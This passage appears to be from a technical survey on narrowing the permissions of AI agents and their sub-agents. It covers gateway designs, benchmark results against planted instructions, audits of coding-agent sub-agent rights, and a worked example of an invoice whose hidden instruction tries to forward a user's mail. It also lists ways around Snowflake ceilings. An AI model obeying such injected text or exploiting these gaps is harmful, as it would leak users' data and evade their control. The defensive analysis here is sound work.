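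Muruaga's system has a gateway outside the model that narrows the rights itself. Each agent has a scope (R, A, D, X), where R is the resources it may use, A the kinds of action it may take, D the classes of data it may handle, and X the combinations of actions it may not perform. The gateway combines the parent's scope with the limits of the child's role:

(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂).

A sub-agent gets a permission only if both its parent agent's scope and its own role include it, and it inherits every prohibition from either one. Even if the parent delegates all its rights, the sub-agent receives only those its role includes. But that role may allow more than the current subtask requires.

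The gateway also limits how much damage each agent could do. An organization scores its resources from 0 to 1 and sets a ceiling for the first agent, which by default falls by 30% at each handover. In Muruaga's illustrative scores, sending an outside email scores 0.78 and using a shared team document scores 0.40. If the parent's ceiling is 1 and the session has used none of it, the child's ceiling is 0.7. The child can use the document but can't send the email, even if its scope mistakenly allows sending. The child also inherits whatever its parent has used up, so starting a new agent doesn't reset the amount used.

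Attenuation alone doesn't prevent sub-agents from causing harm by combining their rights. Suppose one sub-agent may read confidential documents and another may send outside email. If the first passes a document to the second, the second can leak it. Muruaga's gateway records which kinds of action have occurred in the whole session. If the policy forbids combining confidential reading with outside email, the gateway refuses whichever comes second. The policy can also forbid longer sequences, such as reading a document, writing a copy and then sending the copy internally.

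Maya's task combines reading private mail with writing to someone outside. Muruaga allows a task declared in advance to lift the ban on a pair of actions if the task explicitly authorizes both. Maya's task would qualify, but the forwarding the attacker wants involves the same two kinds of action. Muruaga leaves checks on a call's arguments to other systems, so one of them would have to restrict the recipient to her accountant.

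### How well the gateway blocked attacks

Muruaga tested the system on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks of planted instructions. In the AgentDojo security test, he inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate call. The test therefore measures what the gateway stops when the model has already failed to resist the attack.

| Benchmark and attack | Success without the gateway | Success with it |
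|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, leaking data | 75% to 100%, depending on the setting | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating data | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The direct-harm attacks that succeeded needed only one permitted action, so there was no forbidden combination to detect. The protection against data theft also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, the success rate of data-theft attacks on InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%.

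The gateway also made agents less useful. Under strict enforcement, Claude Sonnet 4.6's task completion rate fell by 13.9 percentage points across 949 combinations of a user task and an injection. With simulated human approvals, it fell by 8.6 points. In a comparison on AgentDojo, Progent with hand-written policies also stopped every attack, and its agents' completion rate was 1.6 points higher on average.

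These results support the ban on combinations more than the narrowing of rights between agents. Muruaga tested the narrowing in 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight handovers, and all gave the expected result. He built these scenarios to check his own implementation, so they don't show how often the gateway would interfere with a real team of agents.

### What coding agents pass on

Coding agents already use sub-agents routinely, and recent audits found little narrowing of the rights passed to them. Li and colleagues tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, each in three permission modes with five runs per mode. In all 45 runs, a sub-agent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could. The test covered only this one right, and five runs per mode can't rule out an occasional exception.

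A sub-agent's actual rights can differ from those in its settings. A Claude Code user can choose a permission mode for a sub-agent, but the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* warns that several of the parent agent's modes override it, including auto mode, which is now the default for interactive sessions. The handbook also recommends listing the permitted tools and actions in the sub-agent's instructions. This can prevent misunderstandings, but nothing enforces the list if the model ignores it.

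Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, examined OpenCode, an open-source coding agent whose main agent can run as Build, which writes code, or Plan, which is meant for planning. Either can start sub-agents, including Explore, which is meant for looking through code:

| Agent | Edit files directly | Run shell commands | Write the to-do list | Start sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
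| Build, as the main agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Build, as a sub-agent | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Plan, as the main agent | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explore, as a sub-agent | No | Yes | No | No |

A Build sub-agent loses the rights to organize work but keeps the rights to change the project. The Explore sub-agent can't use the editing tool, but it can still change files by running shell commands. Chen and colleagues checked 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder. The main Build agent could cause 537 of them alone, and so could every kind of sub-agent it could start, including Explore.

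Some OpenCode sub-agents have permissions that their parents lack. The Plan agent can't edit ordinary project files directly, but it can start a Build sub-agent that can. Both main agents must ask the user before using the reading tool to open a ".env" file, which often contains passwords, but the Explore sub-agent can open one without asking. OpenCode takes most of a sub-agent's permissions from its preset rather than from its parent, so the rule Rights(child) ⊆ Rights(parent) doesn't hold for these tools.

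Chen and colleagues call it "authority replication" when a new agent can do alone what an existing agent could already do alone. Such agents provide no extra check and give an attacker more agents to hijack. The team found the same pattern in Codex, but Gemini CLI has some narrower sub-agents. Its Investigator can only read, although its Generalist has the same authority as the main agent in every mode that allows shell commands.

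Users seldom report that an agent started unnecessary sub-agents or gave them excessive permissions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, counted 42 such cases (0.6%), compared with 498 (7.5%) in which an agent acted outside its task. Excessive permissions may be more common than these counts suggest, since users have little reason to notice a right that a sub-agent never used.

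### When a sub-agent needs more

Narrow grants can also stall the work. Suppose Maya's assistant gives its sub-agent access to only the 12 messages. When the sub-agent finds the link to the shared drive, it can't open the file, so it has to stop, ask for help or report an incomplete total.

If the assistant already has the right to read that file, it can issue another grant without going beyond what Maya authorized. If it doesn't, no agent in the chain can supply the right. *AgentCap* (2026), a design for signed grants, treats a request to pass on more rights than the parent holds as malformed. Someone outside the chain has to decide, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes suspending an agent until a person, another system or an agent with more authority answers. This is safe but slow, and the delay is worse if other sub-agents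 are waiting for the result.

A parent could avoid some delays by granting more at the start, such as access to the whole shared drive. The sub-agent could then open the linked file at once, but it could also follow instructions in an invoice to open any other file on the drive. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests having an outside verifier check some handovers before the parent makes them. The verifier might catch an overly broad grant, but it wouldn't know about the link either, because nobody has read the invoice yet.

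Letting the assistant ask on the sub-agent's behalf creates a different problem. After reading the hidden instruction, the sub-agent might tell the assistant that it needs to send the invoices to the outside address to have them checked. If the assistant repeats this to Maya in its own words, she may not realize that the idea came from an invoice. If the assistant has a broad right to send mail, it might send the invoices itself, even though the sub-agent was never given the right to send them.

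Reid and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy between agents. They note that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction, and they recommend rechecking authorization at every privileged action. In Maya's case, that check works only if the assistant's own right to send is limited to her accountant.

*AESP* (2026), a protocol for agents that make payments, always sends a sub-agent's request to the human and doesn't let the parent agent approve it. The human also gets a list of the agents between them and the sub-agent. Maya would see that the request came from the sub-agent reading her invoices. To judge it, she would also need to see the invoice that prompted it, since a request to open the linked file and a request to write to the attacker would come from the same sub-agent.

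## How the layers combine, and what each one adds

When a sub-agent asks to open the linked file, the software must check that Maya herself has access to it, that her task calls for it, and that the agent has reached a step that needs it. It must also check that reading the file wouldn't complete a combination of operations that her organization forbids. If any check fails, the software should refuse the call or ask someone with the authority to allow it.

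### The combination rule

Let U be the set of operations that Maya may perform and may delegate, T the set that her task calls for, and S the set open at the current step. Let H be the set of operations that have already taken place in the session. The agent may carry out an operation a only if

- a ∈ U ∩ T ∩ S, and
- H ∪ {a} contains no forbidden combination.

The second condition depends on what the agent has already done, so it can't be one more set in the intersection. The software refuses whichever operation would complete the combination, as Muruaga's gateway does.

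A session is sometimes too small a unit for this check. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, points out that harmless-looking permissions can combine across agents, as when one agent writes to a file that another reads. Parkinson and colleagues cover part of the problem by having sub-agents share their parent's session history, but this method can't follow data that passes to an unrelated agent. Parisel would instead map in advance which agents can influence each other through shared resources or direct messages. Such a map overstates the danger because it includes influence that may never occur.

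Other designs use similar intersections. In *Overlaying Governance*, an agent can view a folder only if someone who may view it has delegated to the agent and the agent has an active session in the part of the organization the folder belongs to. If the delegation expires after an hour, or the session ends, the agent loses access, but people keep their own.

ATH Protocol's *scope intersection* rule gives a token only the permissions that the service approved for the agent, the user consented to, and the agent requested. This limits the agent to its task less than it appears to, because the agent itself chooses what to request. A hijacked agent could request everything that the service approved and the user consented to.

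When layers are intersected, the other layers may still stop the agent from using excess rights that a model puts in T, but they can't restore a needed right that the model leaves out. Adding a layer can therefore limit an attacker further, but it can also make more legitimate calls fail.

The rule also assumes that every limit survives until the final check. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records the summary and the recipient correctly, but the system then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service finds the credential valid and would deliver the summary to Bob as well. If P is the set of effects the user approved, and E is the set of effects that the credentials and checks actually let through, then the system preserves the policy only if

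E ⊆ P.

In Maya's case, a component that knows the accountant's address has to check the message before it reaches the mail service, unless the service can check the recipient itself. The comparison can also go out of date. If a tool starts forwarding its input to an outside company, E grows even though the tool's name and arguments stay the same.

### Who may relax each layer

Somebody has to be able to loosen each layer, or the agent could never read the linked file. It matters who that is:

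| Layer | Who may relax it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The user's rights | The resource's owner or an administrator | A supplier shares a file with Maya |
| The task's rights | The user, within her own rights and her organization's policy | Maya approves reading the linked file |
| The step's rights | The checker, within the task's rights | The checker opens sending once the total is ready |
| Forbidden combinations | The organization's security staff, or the owner for a single use | Maya approves the exact message to her accountant |

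Maya can widen the task because the agent is working for her, but she can't widen her own rights. If the supplier never shared the file with her, her approval shouldn't let the agent open it, even if the agent's software holds a credential that would.

Choosing something within a grant takes less authority than expanding the grant. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user permits an agent to write to a partner company's contact. The agent may use a trusted directory to identify the contact as Alice, since that only fills in a choice the user has made. A request in a document to copy in Bob would add a new recipient, which the document has no authority to do.

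A system that restricts the form of an answer must still establish that the source has the authority to give it. Suppose a workflow asks a source whether a confidential draft may leave the company, and accepts only "yes" or "no". An attacker who controls the source can't add hidden instructions, but can still release the draft by answering "yes".

Sometimes the agent can avoid the question by choosing another plan. Zhou and Zhang argue that it should first look for a plan π whose required permissions A(π) fit within the current grant G:

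A(π) ⊆ G.

In the paper's example, an agent could prepare a report locally or with a hosted analysis service. If both methods are good enough, the local one avoids disclosing the records to another company. MiniScope's solver wouldn't compare the two methods, because it only minimizes the permissions for the plan the agent submits. If no adequate plan fits within the agent's current rights, the agent can request more rights or offer a reduced result. Maya's agent could send a total for 11 invoices and say that one is missing, though she probably wants all 12.

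People also need to be able to tighten a layer after relaxing it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* surveyed 21 papers and open-source systems and found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had granted, although most of the commercial agents it reviewed do.

The ban on certain combinations of operations is the hardest layer to relax safely, because it exists for cases where each operation looks reasonable on its own. Parkinson and colleagues allow approval for a single use, and they also allow a trusted component to clean the data and pass it to a separate session. Starting a new session doesn't remove the risk if the agent then reads the same private data and the same untrusted text again.

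### When an agent must do what its user can't

Some agents are useful because they can do something their users can't. Suppose an employee asks an assistant for her latest payslip. She is allowed to see the payslip, but she has no account on the payroll database and shouldn't have one. The assistant can't help her under a strict reading of U. Giving the assistant access to the whole database brings back the salary-database attack, in which any employee can ask for everyone's pay.

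The rule can accommodate this with a small set of exceptions E:

a ∈ (U ∪ E) ∩ T ∩ S.

The set E contains only operations that the resource's owner lets this user trigger through the agent. Here its only operation would be reading the signed-in employee's payslip. The ban on dangerous combinations still applies.

Operating systems have long had such exceptions, including the sudo command that *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* takes as a model. Hardy's compiler had one too, but its licence covered a whole directory, and customers could supply the file name.

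The payroll assistant needs safeguards against the same mistake:

- The payroll owner decides what goes into E, and neither the employee nor the agent can add to it.
- Trusted software takes the employee number from her sign-in. If the model supplied it, a hidden instruction could change it.
- The database returns only that payslip, so the agent never has other salaries in its context.
- The right closes after the call, and the log names both the employee and the agent.

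The owner should also look for exceptions that don't involve reading data. Parisel notes that an agent without access to sensitive data may still have the authority to approve someone else's access. An assistant that can approve access requests could expose the payroll database without opening it.

A scheduled agent may have no user. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes giving such an agent a service identity with its own ceiling on rights, which replaces U and must be maintained separately.

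### AWS puts limits on several identities

Amazon's cloud business publishes guidance that distributes these limits over several identities. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* distinguishes the agent's entry in a directory from three identities that carry limits when the agent acts:

| Identity | What it represents | Limits that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Service identity | The role under which the agent's software calls AWS | Broad limits on what the agent can ever do |
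| Transaction identity | The context of a single call to the agent | Limits on particular operations |
| User identity | The user's details, which travel with the agent's calls | Limits based on the user's rights, which the resource checks |

The service role starts with no permissions, and an administrator adds only what the agent's tasks require. A "permission boundary" caps the role's permissions, and it still applies if someone, or the agent itself, later changes the role's policy. For each task, the software requests temporary credentials that last 15 to 60 minutes and have a narrower policy. An agent that briefly needs higher privileges can get them through a separate workflow, which revokes them when the operation ends.

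Administrators can add conditions to a role, such as a permitted region, time of day or source network. These conditions leave the role's list of permissions unchanged but make a stolen credential harder to use. Another set of rules covers every agent account in the organization and can forbid a service altogether.

The user layer matters most at the gateway, a component that connects agents to their tools. A gateway has one role, which has to cover everything its tools need, so it may have rights that a particular user lacks. AWS has the gateway pass along the user's identity so that each service behind it can apply that user's limits. If one of those services checks only the gateway's role, the salary-database attack works again.

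The guidance is less specific about T. Customers are supposed to issue credentials with the permissions each task requires, but they have to work out those permissions themselves. For the service role, AWS recommends a tool that proposes policies from logs of past access. Logs are good for finding permissions that nobody uses, but they are a poorer guide to what a task needs, because an agent that habitually picks overpowered tools will leave logs that seem to justify those tools.

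AWS also warns against widening a role whenever an agent gets an access error. The agent may have attempted something it shouldn't, and permissions added this way tend to stay. AWS recommends reviewing unused permissions every quarter.

### Snowflake puts a ceiling on the user's rights

Snowflake, a company that hosts data warehouses, takes a simpler approach. By default, an agent working for a customer's employee inherits all of that employee's rights. A Restricted Session Scope can remove some of those rights while the agent is active, but can never add any. According to Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), the version that administrators manage became generally available on September 3, 2026. A version that users manage in Snowflake's own agent, CoCo, followed on September 14.

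Up to three ceilings can apply at once. An administrator can set one for an account or a user, the user can set one for a chat, and an application can attach one to a token. The agent's rights are then

U ∩ A ∩ C ∩ K,

where A, C and K are the ceilings from the administrator, the chat and the token. An absent ceiling drops out of the formula.

An example in Snowflake's *Restricted Session Scope for agents* lets agents read any data their users can read, but write only to a shared test database and the user's personal one. The definition uses a placeholder for the personal database, so it works for every employee. The scope also stops the agent from switching to three powerful administrative roles, and it blocks anything the definition doesn't list.

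An agent can't loosen its ceiling from inside the session. A user can switch a chat to another restriction but can't relax the limit without starting a new chat. An administrator can change a named ceiling from a session that the ceiling doesn't govern, and the new version applies from the next request, even in sessions already open.

Snowflake calls the feature a first step toward task-scoped boundaries. But the administrator's ceiling stays the same whether the agent is fixing a report or answering a question about sales, so by the task test it isn't intent-based. The chat ceiling comes closer because a user can choose read-only access for a job that only involves reading, though they have to remember to do so each time.

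The documentation also describes several ways around a ceiling:

- Blocking a role stops the agent from activating it, but doesn't remove rights that the agent's main role inherits from it.
- Snowflake doesn't recognize every agent. One that connects through an ordinary programming interface with the user's key or personal access token normally keeps the user's full rights.
- A policy for one user replaces the account's policy entirely. If the user's policy sets no ceiling for agents, the account's ceiling no longer protects that user.
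- Some stored procedures, which are programs kept in the database, run with their owner's rights. Under one of the ready-made read-only ceilings, an agent can still start such a procedure, and the procedure can change tables.

The stored procedure is the kind of exception the payroll assistant needs, and it can be safe because people can inspect its code before an agent uses it. But an administrator who reads "read-only" literally might not realize the exception exists, so another ready-made ceiling excludes stored procedures.

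Snowflake reports that many early customers began with read-only access and set narrower or broader ceilings after watching what their agents did. This is a sensible way to start, but a read-only agent with Maya's rights could still collect all the customer records she can see and put them in its answer.

### What each layer added in Noyan's test

Neither company has published a measurement of what each of its layers contributes. Noyan measured this by adding layers one at a time and counting the rights each removed.

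The test in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* used 600 requests from the invented six-department company. A language model wrote the requests from the company's policy without seeing the list of permissions. A second call to a language model labelled each request with the fewest permissions it needed. Each of the 15 permissions, such as reading the database or sending external email, corresponded to a credential a company could issue.

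A reviewer relabelled 60 of the requests without seeing the model's answers. The reviewer's labels differed from the model's in at least one place in 20 of the 60. After rechecking these, the reviewer decided that the human label was wrong in 10 and the model's in 8, and couldn't settle the other 2. The labels are therefore fairly reliable, but only one person checked them.

The requests also exposed mistakes in the department ceilings. In the first version, 46 requested permissions fell outside the department's ceiling, mostly because the ceilings lacked permissions needed for ordinary work. Security staff, for instance, had no right to read email. Noyan revised the ceilings and the policy, then generated the requests again, and 3 such cases remained.

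The layers worked as follows:

1. A fixed table gave each department's agents the permissions on its role ceiling.
2. A classifier with 355 million parameters predicted which permissions the request needed. Noyan trained it on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100. It had to be more confident to grant a high-risk permission than a low-risk one.
3. Three rules removed dangerous combinations, such as reading the database and making web requests. Departments whose official work required a combination were exempt from the rule against it.

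The risk weights of the 15 permissions, from 1 to 3 each, add up to 31. If an agent keeps a set of permissions G with total weight w(G), the share of exposure removed is

(31 − w(G)) / 31.

These are the averages over the 100 test requests:

| Layers in use | Weight removed, out of 31 | Share removed | Tasks that lost a needed right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceilings | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
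| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceilings and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| Both, and forbidden combinations | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

The classifier accounted for most of the reduction in exposure. The starting point somewhat exaggerates the total reduction because it gives every agent all 15 permissions, more than any department's ceiling allows. Role ceilings are a more realistic starting point, and the classifier removed 78.3% of the exposure they left.

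### Why the removed share is a weak measure

The removed share includes rights the task needed, so an agent with no rights would score 100% and be useless. Adding role ceilings to the classifier raised the score slightly. The gain came from two tasks, and in both the ceiling made the system worse by removing a right the task needed.

A perfect classifier wouldn't have scored much higher than the real one's 84.2%. The real classifier left the agent with rights that had a total weight of 4.89 per task on average, of which only 0.53 was unnecessary. A perfect classifier would have kept the other 4.36 and also the needed rights that the real one withheld. In 21 of the 100 tasks, the real classifier withheld at least one needed right with a weight of 1 or more, so a perfect classifier could have scored at most about 85%. It could have scored lower than the real one if the withheld rights were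 mostly high-risk.

The share of tasks that lose a needed right is therefore at least as important. Before running the experiments, Noyan set two requirements for using the system to block actions. Fewer than 10% of tasks had to lose a needed right, and precision, the share of granted rights that tasks needed, had to average at least 0.90 across the permissions. The recommended classifier met the precision requirement with 0.915, but 21% of tasks lost a needed right. Because the test included only 100 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from about 14% to 30%.

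None of the other settings met both requirements. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger general-purpose model given six examples, withheld needed rights in 14% of tasks at the same thresholds, but its precision fell to 0.865. Using a fixed list of allowed cases for external email lowered the share of tasks in which the smaller classifier withheld needed rights to 18%.

Noyan suggests that the permissions are now a bigger obstacle than the classifier. Permission to read the database accounted for 34% of the weighted rights that the classifier granted unnecessarily. That permission covers both harmless and confidential tables, so even a perfect prediction would sometimes grant too much access. Separate permissions for sensitive data would help, and so would checks on each operation.

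A company could also run the system without blocking anything. The agent would keep its role's rights, and the software would log each call that the full system would have refused. This would give no direct protection, but it would show how often the classifier is wrong about real work.

The test is also limited because the training and test requests came from the same invented departments, and none contained an attack. The classifier reads only the original request, so it misses needs that arise during the task, such as access to Maya's linked file.

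### What the forbidden combinations added

The combination rules removed nothing from the recommended classifier's output, but this is a poor reason to discard them, because all the requests were legitimate and the rules exempted the combinations that legitimate work needed. In Muruaga's tests, which did include attacks, deleting one forbidden pair from the rules let many more data thefts succeed.

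Noyan also tested what would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier and the agent fell back on its role's rights. In that case, the rules reduced the weight of the ceilings for three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nothing changed for the other three departments.

Most of the blocked tasks failed because the rules were applied before the task began. For example, a security employee's agent needs to make a web request. Its role also lets it read the database, so the rule removes its right to make the request, even though the task doesn't need the database. Of the 57 tasks that the rules blocked, 56 didn't need both rights. A checker that waited until the agent tried to use the second right would have let those 56 through. Noyan recommends this arrangement but hasn't tested it.

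### Maya's 15 calls under five schemes

The layers' effects on Maya's job are easy to count, although nobody has tested them in an experiment. Suppose her agent attempts all 15 calls and, after reading the hidden instruction, also tries once to forward her mail. Suppose also that Maya has access to the linked file and answers every question correctly, and that the software has understood her request.

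"Messages exposed" is the number of messages the agent can read, including any that Maya approves one at a time. "Possible recipients" is the number of addresses it can write to, again including any she approves one at a time. A needed call counts as refused if it fails and Maya gets no chance to allow it. The last column is the total number of permission questions during the job.

| Scheme | Messages exposed | Possible recipients | Needed calls refused | Questions to Maya |
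|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-based rights alone | 10,000 | Any address | 0 | 0 |
| A task permission set | 12 | Any address | 1 | 0 |
| Operation checks | 12 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Approval of every call | 12 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| All layers together | 12 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The task permission set is the policy that Progent might write at the start, with no later changes. It covers this month's invoices but leaves the recipient open, so the agent could still send those 12 messages to the attacker. It also blocks the linked file. Other systems would give different numbers in this row. Conseca might limit the recipient to the accountant, while MiniScope's scopes would expose the whole mailbox.

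For operation checks, the table follows PAuth, so Maya gets two prompts for the linked file and the final message. She also gets a prompt about the forwarding, which she refuses to allow. If she has to approve every call, she answers 15 questions about the job and one about the forwarding.

When all the layers are combined, the software asks Maya about a call only if it fails a single layer and she is allowed to relax that layer. The linked file is outside the original task, so the software asks her about it. The message to her accountant is part of the task but completes a forbidden combination, so the software asks again and shows her the exact text. The forwarding fails both layers, so the software refuses it without asking.

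Without the hidden instruction, Maya would get two approval prompts under either operation checks or the full set of layers. If the instruction is present and she approves every prompt without reading it, the forwarding succeeds under operation checks and under approval of every call. With all layers it still fails, because she is never asked to approve it. She could still approve a message to her accountant with false bank details in it.
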